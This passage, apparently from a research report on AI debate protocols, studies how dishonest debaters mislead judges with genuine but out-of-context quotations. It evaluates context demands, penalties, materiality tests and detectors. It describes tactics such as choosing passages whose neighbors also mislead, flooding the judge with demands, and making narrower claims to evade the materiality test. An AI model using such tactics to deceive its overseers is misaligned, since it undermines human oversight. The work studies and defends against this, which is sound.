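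Longer blocks contain more text, which could by itself improve the score, so Wang and colleagues compared only citations with a similar total number of sentences. Among citations totaling four to seven sentences, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.51 when it cited separate sentences and 0.69 when it cited a block of four. The margins of error for these two figures overlap, but across 16 combinations of model and total length, the best-scoring block was always longer than the shortest available, and in 12 it had four or eight sentences.

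Adding one neighboring sentence on each side of a quoted sentence makes an excerpt of three sentences, and adding two on each side makes five, so both are near the lower end of that range. One version of *RefVerifier* (2026), a tool for checking citations in scientific manuscripts, searches the cited paper in overlapping windows of three sentences, or five when the claim is about a cause or a prediction. The default version gives a model the full paper instead.

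Part of the advantage of longer blocks comes from the scoring. A block counts as relevant if any of it is relevant, so a longer block passes more easily. The score for whether the whole citation supports the statement does not have this bias. That score was highest at a length below the maximum in 15 of the 16 combinations, and Wang and colleagues attribute the decline at longer lengths to irrelevant text that distracts the model.

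Another explanation is that longer blocks leave room for fewer separate passages. When the total is limited to between 16 and 31 sentences, a model can cite four blocks of four but only one block of sixteen. On questions that required facts from separate documents, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.60 with blocks of four and 0.46 with blocks of sixteen. On summaries of government reports, where evidence runs through long continuous passages, it scored 0.83 with blocks of four and 0.90 with blocks of sixteen. A debater with scattered evidence and a fixed allowance faces the same constraint, even if the judge reads everything attentively.

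The evidence that long excerpts make the decisive words harder for human readers to find is weaker. Wang and colleagues annotated 200 statements themselves. They often had to read beyond the citation when cited blocks were one or two sentences long, and finding the relevant part became the main work when blocks had sixteen or more. They present this as an impression and did not measure time or accuracy. Choi and colleagues asked raters to compare a sentence with a full paragraph as the answer to a question, with the answer highlighted in both. Raters preferred the sentence 741 times and the paragraph 505 times, but the difference was not statistically significant after accounting for variation between raters and questions. The raters were also imagining looking up an answer on a phone, so their preferences are a poor guide to what a judge needs when one debater is trying to deceive them.

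### Passages whose neighbors also mislead

A dishonest debater who knows the rule will look for quotations that still mislead when the required surrounding text is included. For example, a report might devote a whole paragraph to the findings of an old survey and reject them only in a later chapter. Every sentence around the quotation then supports the wrong answer, and if the protocol doesn't count the added text against the debater's quotation limit, the debater can show the judge more misleading evidence.

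We can estimate how much protection remains by extending the earlier calculation about selection, in which each statement about a corroded cable had a 10% chance of sounding reassuring. If half of those statements have a correction within the required surrounding text, the rule reduces the chance that a statement is usable from 10% to 5%. The table shows the chance that a report on a corroded cable contains at least one usable statement. It also shows how confident an initially undecided judge should be, after reading one such statement, that the cable is sound, assuming every report on a sound cable contains one.

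| Statements about the cable | Usable statement exists, no rule | Usable statement exists, with rule | Judge's confidence, no rule | Judge's confidence, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 61% | 37% | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 88% | 64% | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| 50 | 99% | 92% | 0.50 | 0.52 |

In a short report, the rule blocks many misleading quotations and makes an honest debater's quotation more convincing. But in a report with fifty statements, a dishonest debater can almost always find one that satisfies the rule, so a judge who has read the surrounding text should be barely more confident than before the debate.

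## Letting the opponent or the judge demand more context

A rule that requires surrounding text adds the same amount to every quotation, whether or not the quotation needs it, and a dishonest debater can search for a passage that misleads even with the added text. The opponent has also read the source and often knows which quotation is misleading and where in the source the correction is. An expansion rule lets the opponent, or a suspicious judge, demand more of the source when a quotation seems misleading. None of the debate experiments tested such a rule, so the case for it rests on one experiment with film reviews, the advice of people who have judged debates, courtroom practice and economic theory.

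### How a demand works

Opponents can already answer a quotation by quoting another passage. If they demand more context instead, the added text does not use up their quotation allowance, and software prints it, so the debater who chose the quotation cannot refuse. One workable version of this procedure has six steps.

1. A debater submits a turn. Software verifies the quotations and records where each one begins and ends in the source.
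2. Before the judge sees the turn, the opponent may demand up to 500 characters of added text for any quotation. The opponent can extend the quotation in either direction or name a passage elsewhere in the source.
3. Software prints the added text beside the quotation, labels it with the name of the debater who demanded it, and releases everything to the judge together.
4. In their next turn, the opponent may explain why the added text matters.
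5. The judge reports a probability for each answer and may demand more text.
6. Each debater has three demands for the whole debate, and gets a demand back if it changes the judge's mind.

The numbers are illustrative, but a designer has to settle each of these points. In the first bridge report, the opponent needs about 120 characters after the quoted sentence, so a single demand is enough. In the second, extending the quotation doesn't help, but the opponent can name the passage in the appendix. In the third, the opponent needs all three demands to show the survey's date, the method and the rust-colored water, and then has to explain how they fit together.

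Letting the opponent or judge demand any passage makes distant context available, but it also gives a dishonest debater a new way to mislead. If an honest debater quotes the later discovery of corrosion, the opponent could demand that an older, reassuring sentence be printed beside it. Restricting demands to text next to the quotation would prevent this, but it would also exclude the appendix. It seems better to allow any passage and let the other debater extend it in turn.

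The limit on demands protects the judge from having to read too much. If both debaters use three demands of 500 characters and get none back, the judge reads up to 3,000 extra characters, which takes about two and a half minutes at 1,200 characters a minute. Judges in the New York University experiment read about 3,600 characters in an average human debate, so the demands would nearly double their reading. With ten demands each, the added text could be almost three times as long as the debate.

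Holding back a speech from the judge while the opponent demands more context would fit existing practice. Michael and colleagues waited until both debaters had submitted their latest speeches before showing either to the judge, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write and the delay could have identified them.

### An opponent who could only quote

In 2020, Ought published the experiment closest to this rule. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. The expert then argued for the claim in the form of a tree. In a depth-1 tree, quotations support the main claim directly. In a depth-2 tree, quotations support several smaller claims, which support the main claim.

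A second expert, who had also read the review, tried to undermine each step. This expert could only quote up to 200 characters of the review, without explanation, to show that the review did not support a claim or that the first expert had taken a quotation out of context.

Each judge saw one step of an argument with its rebuttal and estimated how likely the claim in that step was to be true. The researchers meant for no judge to see a whole argument. At least four people judged each step. The researchers took the estimate at a chosen percentile and accepted the step if that estimate was above a chosen threshold. They accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

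The analysis covered 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. The depth-2 versions contained 207 steps and received 1,552 judgments. People who saw a claim with no evidence guessed no better than chance, so the judges had little to rely on except the arguments and quotations.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 10 | 14 |
| False claims | 1 | 24 |

The method accepted 11 claims, 10 of which were true, for a precision of 0.91. There were 24 true claims in total, so its recall was 10 out of 24, or 0.42.

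These figures are biased upward because the researchers chose the percentile and threshold after seeing the data, picking the settings that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 0.8. Other settings gave much worse results for the same judgments.

| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
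| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 |

With seven or eight judgments per step, the 1st percentile is almost the same as the lowest estimate, so under the best setting, one judge's very low estimate for one step was enough to reject a claim. This setting rejected nearly all the false claims but also more than half of the true ones. When the researchers used the median judgment and a threshold of 75%, four in ten accepted claims were false.

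The experiment also had no condition with supporting quotations but no rebuttals, so it doesn't show how much the second expert's quotations helped. The cases in which those quotations failed are more useful to a protocol designer.

One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The first expert supported it with two quotations from a review, "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults in their twenties. Several remarks in the review show this, including one that a member of the group is a college graduate, but they are scattered through perhaps 5,000 characters of text. The second expert could show the judge only 200 characters, about 4% of the review. Quoting the remark about the graduate would prove only that one member was too old for high school. To correct the judge's view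 of the whole group, the expert needed to gather several remarks and explain that the reviewer was calling adults "kids".

A larger allowance would have solved some of these cases, since 300 characters were sometimes enough. It would not have helped when the problem was a lack of evidence. Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world despite a ban in China. To support it, the first expert claimed that the reviewer emphasized the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. In fact, the reviewer was excited about the spread of its artistic view of history. Judges didn't notice that the supporting claims failed to establish the conclusion, and the second expert couldn't point this out by quoting the review, because no quote can show that a statement is missing from the text.

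Under one of the less strict settings, judges had overlooked the absence of key evidence in eight of the nine false claims the method accepted. Ought proposed letting the second expert make claims too, each supported by quotations and open to rebuttal, but had not tested this. An opponent in an ordinary AI debate can already argue in their own words. A protocol that adds context demands should keep that right, because a sentence of explanation may help the opponent more than another 500 characters of source.

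### Judges who ask for surrounding text

A judge can also ask for context, but must ask without knowing what is in the source. In the New York University experiment, judges could ask the debaters for anything between rounds. Michael and colleagues held regular feedback sessions, mostly about consultancies and AI debaters, and recorded the participants' advice. Judges recommended asking a consultant to expand particular quotations, identified by the location numbers beside the text. They also suggested asking the consultant to show and explain parts of the story it had not mentioned, even parts chosen at random, because this might force a dishonest consultant into a contradiction. With AI debaters, they advised asking for the text around quotations already given.

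Participants were less hopeful about asking for evidence for the other side, since a dishonest consultant can reply that there is none. All this is advice from experienced judges, and the researchers did not test whether judges who followed it were more accurate.

Blind requests are unlikely to find a particular line. The average story had 27,700 characters, so two random 500-character samples have about a 4% chance of including any given point. Participants also suggested asking for one passage from the beginning of the story and one from the end. The judge in the Pashkov consultancy did something similar, demanding the first 500 characters and then the last 500, and the consultant supplied both. The opening showed Pashkov leaving a villa near Moscow, and the ending showed his colleagues wondering whether he was really an American colonel in disguise. Neither passage mentioned the Cubans,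 and the judge's confidence stayed close to 50%.

The judge had a better opportunity several turns earlier, when the consultant ran out of space just before the Cubans' accusation and offered to quote the rest in the next turn. The judge asked for a summary of the story instead. Extending that quotation by about 200 characters would have revealed the crucial evidence, with a fifth as much text as the judge used on the beginning and end of the story.

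In the debate on the same question, the judge had to ask the dishonest debater twice for the exchange about the arms sale. The part the debater finally quoted showed Pashkov pocketing the invoice he later used to frame the Cubans. This supported the correct answer, but it arrived a round late because the dishonest debater controlled its release. Under the procedure above, software would have printed it immediately.

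These two transcripts suggest that a judge should start by extending quotations already shown, especially any that break off mid-event. Letting the judge demand more context is most valuable in consultancy, where nobody else has a reason to ask for it. In debate, it is a useful fallback when the honest debater knows the correction but doesn't realize the judge needs it.

### Rule 106 in American courts

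United States federal courts address the same problem with Rule 106 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. If one party introduces a sentence from a letter but leaves out the next sentence, changing the meaning, the other party can require that the missing part be introduced too. The current wording, as given in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, covers any other part of the statement, or any other statement, "that in fairness ought to be considered at the same time".

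Capra, Saltzburg and Arguello (2023), in *Evidence*, reprint the advisory committee's official note explaining this fairness test. The first party must have created a misleading impression of the statement, and the addition must correct that impression. Being relevant and contradicting the other side's evidence is not enough. For example, if a defendant first denies a crime and later admits it, the defense cannot introduce the denial merely because the prosecution has introduced the admission.

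The committee gives a murder case as an example of a proper addition. A defendant tells the police that he owned the murder weapon but sold it months before the killing. If the prosecution introduces only the statement that he owned it, the jury will think he admitted owning the weapon at the time of the crime.

Before December 2023, the prosecution in some courts could present the first half of a statement and then keep out the second by calling it hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts. Courts disagreed about whether Rule 106 overrode that objection, and the amended rule explicitly does. The committee reasoned that a party who presents a distorted version of a statement gives up the right to object to the correction. The amendment also extended the rule to all statements, including unrecorded speech and sign language.

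The change took time, although many courts already followed much of it. The Colorado Judicial Branch (2025) reprints the committee's 2021 report, which records four years of discussion following a suggestion by Judge Paul Grimm. Team Evidence's *2023 Amendment*, a supplement to a law school casebook, notes that the amendment may not have been strictly necessary but removes any confusion.

Under the rule, the opposing party may require the addition "at that time", which means when the first party introduces the misleading part. The committee kept this wording but noted that many courts also allow the addition later, and that the amendment does not limit their discretion to do so. The rules of an AI debate could similarly have opponents demand context before the judge sees a quotation, and allow later demands as an exception when an opponent finds the context only afterwards.

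Rule 106 can cover distant context because it applies to any other statement that fairness requires. In the second bridge report, the appendix would qualify because it corrects the impression the quoted sentence creates. A protocol that restricted demands to neighboring sentences would be narrower than Rule 106.

Its fairness test is harder to apply to AI debate. In a jury trial, a judge can read the disputed text and decide whether the jury should see it. An AI debate usually has only one judge, who would have to read the text to rule on it, so excluding it afterward would not keep it from them. The designer could appoint a separate person or model to rule, but would then have to trust someone who has read the source. Granting every demand automatically, up to a limit, removes the need for a ruling. Courts also have to decide whether someone made an unrecorded statement, whereas a debate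 protocol can use a string match to confirm that the added text is in the source.

Courts have long used Rule 106, which shows that people can run a context rule in adversarial proceedings, but not how often the rule changes a verdict or whether the changed verdicts are right.

### Whether later context undoes the first impression

The timing of added context matters if a judge who has believed a misleading quotation does not fully recover after seeing the context. McGlone (2005), in *Quoted Out of Context*, reported that a misleading excerpt can keep distorting how readers interpret the words even after they see them in their original context. The finding concerns readers' impressions of what the quoted person meant, not debate verdicts, but it is directly relevant to the order in which a judge sees a quotation and its context.

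Research on corrected news supports the same conclusion. *The continued influence of implied and explicitly stated misinformation in news reports* (2016) describes a well-known pattern in which people keep relying on a mistaken account of an event when they reason about it, even after learning that the account was wrong. Most earlier studies had stated the false cause outright, but news reports often only imply it. Misleading quotations also often imply a false claim without stating it. A judge who reads "The north cable shows no sign of corrosion" infers that the cable is sound, though the quotation doesn't say so. According to *Why Does Misinformation Persist?* (Reynolds, 2020), research suggests that implied misinformation is harder to correct than explicit misinformation, although the reason is still uncertain.

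Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues describe the evidence for this effect as mixed when people form an impression of a person rather than an event. One earlier study found no lasting influence in any of four experiments, though Mickelberg and colleagues suspect that its measure of impressions could have missed one.

These findings don't apply directly to debate. In most of the experiments, people learned that a statement was false, whereas a debate judge has to understand why a genuine quotation means less than it seemed to. That could make the correction harder to absorb. But a debate judge also has an opponent to explain the context and a reason to get the answer right. The judge in the Pashkov debate abandoned an early lean toward the wrong answer, so first impressions are not always permanent.

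The size of the effect in AI debate is unknown, but avoiding it takes little time when the debaters are models, because the opponent can make its demands in seconds, before the judge sees anything. With human debaters, the extra step could add hours or days, and a designer might reasonably save it for high-stakes debates. Demands from the judge can't prevent the effect, since a judge has to see a quotation before asking about it.

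### What an informed opponent can guarantee

Economists have studied when a decision-maker can rely on people who have a stake in the decision. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) considered parties who can withhold information but cannot lie, because the decision-maker can verify whatever they reveal. A debater restricted to verified quotations is in a similar position.

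Even a single party may have to reveal everything if the decision-maker is suspicious enough. Suppose a seller knows a product's quality on a scale from 1 to 10 and can prove it. A buyer who hears nothing might assume an average quality of 5.5. Sellers with a quality of 6 or more would then prove it, so silence would come to mean a quality of 5 or less, with an average of 3. Sellers at 4 and 5 would then prove theirs too, and so on down to the lowest quality. This works only if the buyer knows what the seller could have revealed and draws the right conclusion from silence. The experiments by Enke and others show that many people don't draw that conclusion.

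Competition between parties with opposed interests can make up for a less suspicious decision-maker. Suppose a misleading quotation is about to lead a debate judge to the wrong answer. The honest debater would win by revealing the missing context, so the wrong answer won't stand as long as that debater has the means to reveal it. The judge has to understand the correction but doesn't need to know how debaters select quotations.

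The argument can be stated more exactly. Let E be the source text that the dishonest debater has shown, and let H be the text that the honest debater can add. J(E, H) is the answer that the judge gives after seeing both. The honest debater is sure to win if, for every E that the rules allow,

there is an allowed H for which J(E, H) is the correct answer.

If the rules put no limit on H, the honest debater can show the entire source. The condition then holds whenever a judge who has read all of it would answer correctly. This is the strongest form of the guarantee, and it requires no restriction on what the dishonest debater may quote.

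Real debates fall short of it in several ways. The honest debater may not find or use the relevant passage, a common failure in the human debates that judges got wrong. The judge may also overlook or misunderstand the correction. Most importantly for a protocol designer, the rules limit H. A short H is enough when the correction is a single sentence in an appendix, but if the correction is spread across six passages and the honest debater can show only three, there may be no allowed H that works, even though both debaters know the whole source and nobody can misquote it.

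*Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) showed that some errors are unavoidable when speech is limited. In its model, each of five facts about a question favors one of two debaters, so there are 32 possible combinations. The right answer is the one that at least three facts support. Both debaters know all five facts and neither can lie, but the listener has time to hear only two.

Suppose there are five facts and only one debater speaks, winning by showing two favorable facts that are either both among the first three or both among the last two. A debater with three or more favorable facts can always find such a pair, but a debater with only two sometimes can too, and wins wrongly in 4 of the 32 combinations of favorable and unfavorable facts.

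Now suppose one debater presents a fact and the other may reply with another. The listener decides in advance which facts count as replies to which. For example, only fact 2 might count as a reply to fact 1, while either fact 3 or fact 5 counts as a reply to fact 2. With well-chosen pairings, errors fall to 3 out of 32. Allowing an opponent to reply reduces errors but cannot eliminate them while the listener still hears only two facts.

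The result also gives some support to tying a reply to the statement it answers. A context demand does this automatically when it extends a quotation, because the judge can see what the quoting debater left out. A passage from elsewhere in the source isn't automatically tied to the quotation, so the opponent needs room to explain the connection.

### Charging for demands that change nothing

If demands for context don't count against either debater's allowance, a dishonest debater can use them to overwhelm the judge with irrelevant text. If they count against the demander's allowance, an honest debater has to use some of it to repair the other side's quotations. If they count against the quoting debater's allowance, an opponent can use up an honest debater's allowance by demanding context for fair quotations.

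A compromise is to charge the demander only when the added text changes nothing. Let r be the probability that a demand changes the judge's mind, g the value of doing so, and c the charge for failing. The demand is worthwhile if

r × g > (1 − r) × c.

Suppose a debater is penalized only for demands that fail to change the judge's mind, and changing the judge's mind is worth three times the penalty. The debater should then make any demand with more than a 25% chance of success, while a demand with a 5% chance loses on average. An honest debater who can see that the sentence after a quotation corrects it will almost always avoid the penalty. If every demand were penalized, the same debater would be penalized each time the opponent misled the judge.

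The designer needs to define "changes nothing". One option is to refund a demand when the judge's probability moves at least 10 points toward the demander's answer. A human judge can report a probability before and after reading the added text, but the judge must then see the quotation alone first, which early demands are meant to prevent. With a model judge, software can run one copy on the debate with the added text and another without it, then compare their probabilities. Running several copies of each would be safer, since a model may give slightly different probabilities on identical text.

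Scattered context causes another problem. Suppose the judge in the third bridge report is 90% confident that the cable is sound. Learning the survey's age might lower this to 85%, then learning that the paint wasn't removed might lower it to 77%, and then learning about the rust-colored water might lower it to 30%. If the protocol assesses each demand separately, it penalizes the honest debater for the first two, even though the third would have less effect without them. Debaters should therefore be able to group demands and have the protocol assess them together.

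Whether a debater gets a demand back also depends on the judge's reaction, not on the truth. An honest debater loses a demand if the judge overlooks a good correction, and a dishonest debater gets one back if the added text misleads the judge. Losing a demand should matter little enough that one such mistake doesn't decide the debate.

Exempting useful demands from the opponent's allowance also keeps the opponent's silence informative. In the earlier calculation, the opponent shows the judge an available correction 80% of the time, so silence raises the judge's confidence that the quotation is fair from 0.60 to 0.88. Suppose instead that every demand uses up allowance, and the opponent holds back half of those corrections to save it. Silence then raises the judge's confidence to only 0.71, and an honest debater whose quotation needed no correction loses much of the benefit.

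## Penalizing quotations found to be misleading

A demand for context corrects one quotation, but the debater who used it loses only the advantage it gave. A debater who expects some misleading quotations to get through still has a reason to try them. A penalty rule makes trying them riskier by punishing whoever loses a ruling on a challenged quotation.

The debate experiments did not test this kind of rule either. The evidence comes from a disagreement between two papers on AI debate, from the codes of school and college debate, and from software that looks for misleading statements in the news. The calculations below use invented numbers.

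### Whether to punish every exposed deception

Irving and colleagues suggested instructing the judge to punish any behavior that the opponent reveals as misleading, even if the debate then leaves the original question unanswered. Under this policy, a debater who makes one moving argument and one weaker one should lose if the opponent shows that the weaker one was misleading. The researchers warned that judges might still believe the moving argument, in which case the instructions would have to be explicit.

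Two features of the proposal make this strictness acceptable. The debates train a system that can answer questions without debating, so one wrong verdict does limited harm. Each debater also chooses which answer to defend, and both may choose the same one, so neither has to argue a weak case.

Michael and colleagues relaxed the policy in their experiment, in which they assigned debaters their sides and measured whether judges found the right answer. They did not ask judges to penalize exposed lies as heavily as possible, because honest debaters make mistakes and it can be hard to tell whether a debater has lied. Judges only had to work out which answer the question's author had marked as correct, but they still usually ruled firmly against a debater caught in an obvious lie.

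Some of those rulings were wrong. Sometimes the dishonest debater convinced the judge that the honest one had lied, and sometimes the honest debater had misread the story. In at least one debate, the honest debater lied, thinking it would help. An honest debater's exposed falsehood contributed to 8% of the debates that judges got wrong, or about two of the 154 debates. This figure leaves out any honest mistakes that judges forgave, which would also have produced wrong verdicts under a rule of automatic defeat.

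Michael and colleagues expect a norm of penalizing exposed lies to become more useful as debaters improve. Strict penalties therefore suit skilled debaters in training, and lenient ones suit fallible debaters when someone needs the verdict. A protocol can combine some of both by separating the verdict from the reward. The judge uses everything in the debate to report a probability for each answer, and the protocol deducts the penalty from the debater's training reward. An honest debater who misquotes then loses reward, but the judge doesn't have to choose the wrong answer.

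Punishing only lies would miss misleading quotations, because the quoted words are genuine. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) makes the broader point that the framing of truthful evidence can shape how a human overseer interprets it. A debate can establish a true statement and still leave the overseer with an interpretation that a debater chose strategically. A penalty rule for quotations therefore needs to count some accurate quotations as violations.

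### A test for whether the missing context matters

Every quotation leaves something out, so omission alone can't be a violation. A more useful test is whether the missing context is material, meaning that it would change the verdict on the claim the quotation supports. This adapts the fact-checking test in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, which adds the missing context to the claim. In a debate, the context is added to the quotation instead, and the claim stays the same.

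1. The challenger names the quotation q, the claim S that it supports, and the passages that the quoting debater left out.
2. The accused debater may add further passages. All the added text together is c.
3. One reader sees only q and estimates the probability of S. Another reader sees q and c and does the same.
4. The challenge succeeds if P(S | q) > 0.5 and P(S | q, c) < 0.5.

The second step protects honest debaters. Suppose an honest debater quotes the discovery of corrosion under the bridge's paint, and the dishonest debater challenges the quotation by submitting only the reassuring sentence from the old survey. The honest debater can then add the sentence that gives the survey's age.

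Whoever rules on a challenge can't go by how complete the quotation looks. One of the paper's examples is a claim that "the court" helped secure George W. Bush's presidency by halting the Florida recount. The claim passes even though it leaves the court unnamed, because only the United States Supreme Court fits and naming it would not change the verdict. The sentence about the north cable fails the test, although nothing in it looks missing.

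The materiality test covers quotations that Ought's definition misses. However, it also covers quotations that lower the probability only from 0.51 to 0.49, so a designer should require a minimum drop, such as 0.3. The penalty can also vary. The judge could ignore a quotation that only just fails the test, but declare that a debater has lost if their quotation meets Ought's definition.

A dishonest debater can try to evade the test by making a narrower claim. "An old survey reported no corrosion" remains true whatever context the challenger adds, and a careless judge may still conclude that the cable is sound. Testing the conclusion an ordinary reader would draw prevents this, but it could penalize a debater for something they never asserted. It would be fairer to make debaters state what each quotation shows about the disputed question and how strongly. Irving and colleagues suggest something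 similar for arguments that combine several weak pieces of evidence. Each debater states their confidence in each point, and the opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated that confidence.

The test also passes a quotation that supports a true claim for the wrong reason. An honest debater might argue that the north cable is corroded by quoting "The corrosion is severe" from a passage about the south cable. The full report supports the claim, so a challenge to the quotation fails. The paper treats this mismatch as a problem when the reasons matter as well as the verdict. A designer who cares only about judge accuracy could accept it, but should not if the aim is also to train honest debaters.

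### What human debate codes prohibit

The National Speech & Debate Association (NSDA) sets rules for American high school debate. Under the version of its rules that a district tournament reprinted for the 2026 season, debaters may not use an ellipsis inside a quotation unless the original has one. They can skip words when reading aloud, but the skipped words must stay in the written text so that opponents and judges can examine them. Debaters must also produce the source on request, though a copy of the quoted page and the pages on either side is enough.

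The NSDA defines distortion narrowly, as adding or deleting words in a way that significantly changes the author's conclusion, and gives the example of deleting "not". It separately prohibits citing evidence that the source doesn't contain, and "clipping", which means claiming to have read a whole passage aloud after skipping part of it. It also prohibits straw arguments, which present a view as the author's own when the author raised it only to refute, discredit or characterize it.

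In AI debate, a string match already catches added words and invented quotations. A complete, unaltered sentence that is misleading out of context is harder to catch, and it isn't distortion under the NSDA definition. The sentence about the north cable might count as a straw argument if the report mentions the old finding only to reject it, but probably not if the correction is in an appendix. The three-page rule doesn't help in that case either, because those pages contain nothing that contradicts the quotation.

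The American Forensic Association's *Code of Forensics Program and Forensics Tournament Standards for College and Universities* defines distortion more broadly, to include quoting out of context, misinterpreting evidence so as to alter its meaning, and omitting salient information. Judges decide by comparing the evidence with the original source. The definition covers the bridge quotation in all three versions of the report, but the code has no standard for how much missing context makes a quotation unfair, which the materiality test would supply.

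The National Debate Tournament (2026), a college championship, adopts the American Forensic Association's standards in its rules, revised in March 2026. The rules allow ellipses and add a ban on misrepresenting which part of a quotation a debater read aloud.

| | NSDA | American Forensic Association | National Debate Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions within a quotation | Prohibited | Distortion if the missing information is salient | Allowed with an ellipsis, if not distorting |
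| Quoting out of context | Covered only in part, by the straw argument rule | Distortion | Distortion |
| Penalty for distortion | Loss and disqualification | Loss and zero speaker points | Loss and zero speaker points |
| If a formal allegation fails | Accuser loses | No automatic loss listed | No automatic loss listed |

The codes also vary the penalty with the offense. For a faulty citation, an NSDA judge may ignore the evidence, give it less weight, count the violation in the decision or do nothing. A debater loses the debate for clipping, straw arguments or banned ellipses. The American Forensic Association bars a student with two reported cases of distortion, fabrication or plagiarism in one academic year from its national competitions for twelve months.

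An AI debate protocol could borrow these graded penalties, but the NSDA documents are inconsistent about which violations a debater may formally allege during a round. The reprinted rules penalize straw arguments with a loss but don't include them among those violations. NSDA's *CX, LD, PF*, a student checklist named after three debate formats, does include them. Debaters need a single list of what they can challenge when a failed allegation loses the debate.

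### Who rules, and how sure they must be

When an NSDA debater makes a formal allegation, the judge stops the round, examines the evidence from both sides and decides. At the National Debate Tournament, each judge rules alone. If at least two find a violation, the case goes to a committee that can exclude the team from the elimination rounds.

The debate's judge could decide whether a quotation is misleading after reading the passages that both debaters submit. This is simple, and the judge has to read those passages anyway. But a judge who already favors one answer may be more willing to find quotations that support the other answer misleading. Alternatively, a separate person or model could decide after seeing only the claim, the quotation and the submitted passages. This person or model would not need the full source, but would miss any important passage that neither debater submitted.

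The American Forensic Association requires a vote of at least 4–1 to convict someone in a formal hearing. To see the effect of such a requirement, suppose each voter recognizes a misleading quotation 80% of the time and wrongly condemns a fair one 20% of the time. Suppose also that voters' errors are independent and that one in ten challenged quotations is misleading.

| Votes required | Misleading quotations condemned | Fair quotations condemned | Findings that are correct |
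|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 6% | 64% |
| 4 of 5 | 74% | 0.7% | 92% |

When most challenges are baseless, a single adjudicator who is usually right still upholds more baseless challenges than valid ones. Requiring four votes out of five almost eliminates these false findings but lets more misleading quotations pass. Five copies of one model would help less because they tend to make the same mistakes. Using different models, or including some people, would make the errors more independent.

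People can apply a definition of this kind consistently with enough training. Song, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Contextomized Quotes in News Headlines by Contrastive Learning*, had two journalism students label headline quotations as faithful or distorted. After eight rounds of practice over two weeks, their agreement was 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The students' task was easier than judging verified quotations, because the headlines had changed the speaker's words.

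### Automated detection

Song and colleagues used those labels to test software for finding quotations that change the speaker's meaning. In one Korean article, a financial expert warned that the country might end up like Greece if it didn't protect its finances, but the headline quoted the expert as predicting a debt crisis like Greece's.

Their system converts each quotation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then finds the quotation in the article most similar to the one in the headline, and a classifier predicts whether the two mean the same thing. On 1,600 labeled articles, the system scored 0.77 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. BERT, an older language model they trained for the same task, scored 0.75.

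However, Song and colleagues excluded every headline quotation that appeared word for word in the article, since a string match could find those. Every verified quotation in an AI debate would be excluded for the same reason. Their system would find the identical sentence in the source and have no basis for flagging it. The system is an early step toward automated detection, but it doesn't address verified quotations that mislead out of context.

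The system often wrongly flagged headlines that combined two remarks from different places, such as one comparing life in a city to prison and another complaining about the food. Any detector that compares a claim with one passage at a time could also wrongly flag an honest debater who combines scattered evidence.

Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, tested five recent models on a broader task. The test included 2,216 public messages that fact-checkers had investigated. The models saw each message with a short description of its speaker, date and setting, but not the full evidence. They had to identify how it misled, choosing from six mechanisms such as omission or exaggeration, or label it "not misleading".

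| F1 score | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all seven labels | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Omission or selective presentation | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Not misleading | 0.39 | 0.18 |

Claude Fable 5 had the best average of the five. The low scores for omission are unsurprising, because a model can't identify missing information it has never seen. These scores are a reason not to screen quotations without the source. Whoever rules on a quotation in an AI debate would have the missing passages, and might do much better.

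The scores also don't show how often a model would wrongly judge a fair quotation to be misleading. Only 63 of the messages were not misleading, and Claude Fable 5's F1 score of 0.39 on that label is consistent with it correctly identifying anywhere from 16 to all 63 of them. The rate of false findings is one of the most important numbers for a penalty rule, and measuring it requires many more fair quotations.

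The models were far better at stating what a reader would probably conclude from a message. Their answers fully matched the reference answer in 84% to 97% of cases. A model drafted the reference answers and people then checked them, so the comparison may favor models. Even so, the result suggests that a model could help with a difficult part of the materiality test, which is identifying what readers would probably conclude from a quotation when the debater has stated only a narrow claim.

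Yi also describes a 2026 method by Li and colleagues that compares the interpretation a news preview supports with the one the full article supports. This comparison is close to the materiality test. To adapt the method to AI debate, researchers would have to test it on verified quotations that a debater chose in order to win.

### Whether intent matters

Under the American Forensic Association's code, evidence counts as distorted even if someone other than the debater distorted it. The National Debate Tournament prohibits debaters from misrepresenting which words they read aloud only if the misrepresentation is intentional or negligent. It expects opponents to try to establish intent and clear up any confusion before they make an allegation.

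A penalty for misleading quotation can depend on the quotation alone, without a finding that the debater intended to mislead. Intent is hard to establish in an AI system, and reducing a debater's reward for misleading quotations trains it against careless ones as well as deliberate ones.

A finding that a debater used a misleading quotation also matters for the verdict, because it is evidence about which debater has the wrong answer. The strength of that evidence depends on how often honest debaters make the same mistake. Suppose dishonest debaters use a misleading quotation in 30% of debates and honest debaters do so in 5%. A finding against one debater then multiplies the odds that this debater is dishonest by 6, which should take a previously undecided judge from 50% to 86% confidence. If honest debaters are careless and do it in 15% of debates, the odds only double, and the judge should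 be 67% confident. Automatic defeat treats both findings as proof, so it works better when honest debaters are careful.

### How heavy the penalty should be

Suppose a dishonest debater has a 0.2 chance of winning with fair quotations and a 0.5 chance with a misleading one that nobody detects. If detection means defeat and happens with probability d, the misleading quotation is a bad bet when

(1 − d) × 0.5 < 0.2,

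which means that d must be above 60%. Below that rate, the debater will still use the quotation, although the penalty does reduce the benefit. At a detection rate of 40%, the debater's chance of winning is 0.3 instead of 0.5.

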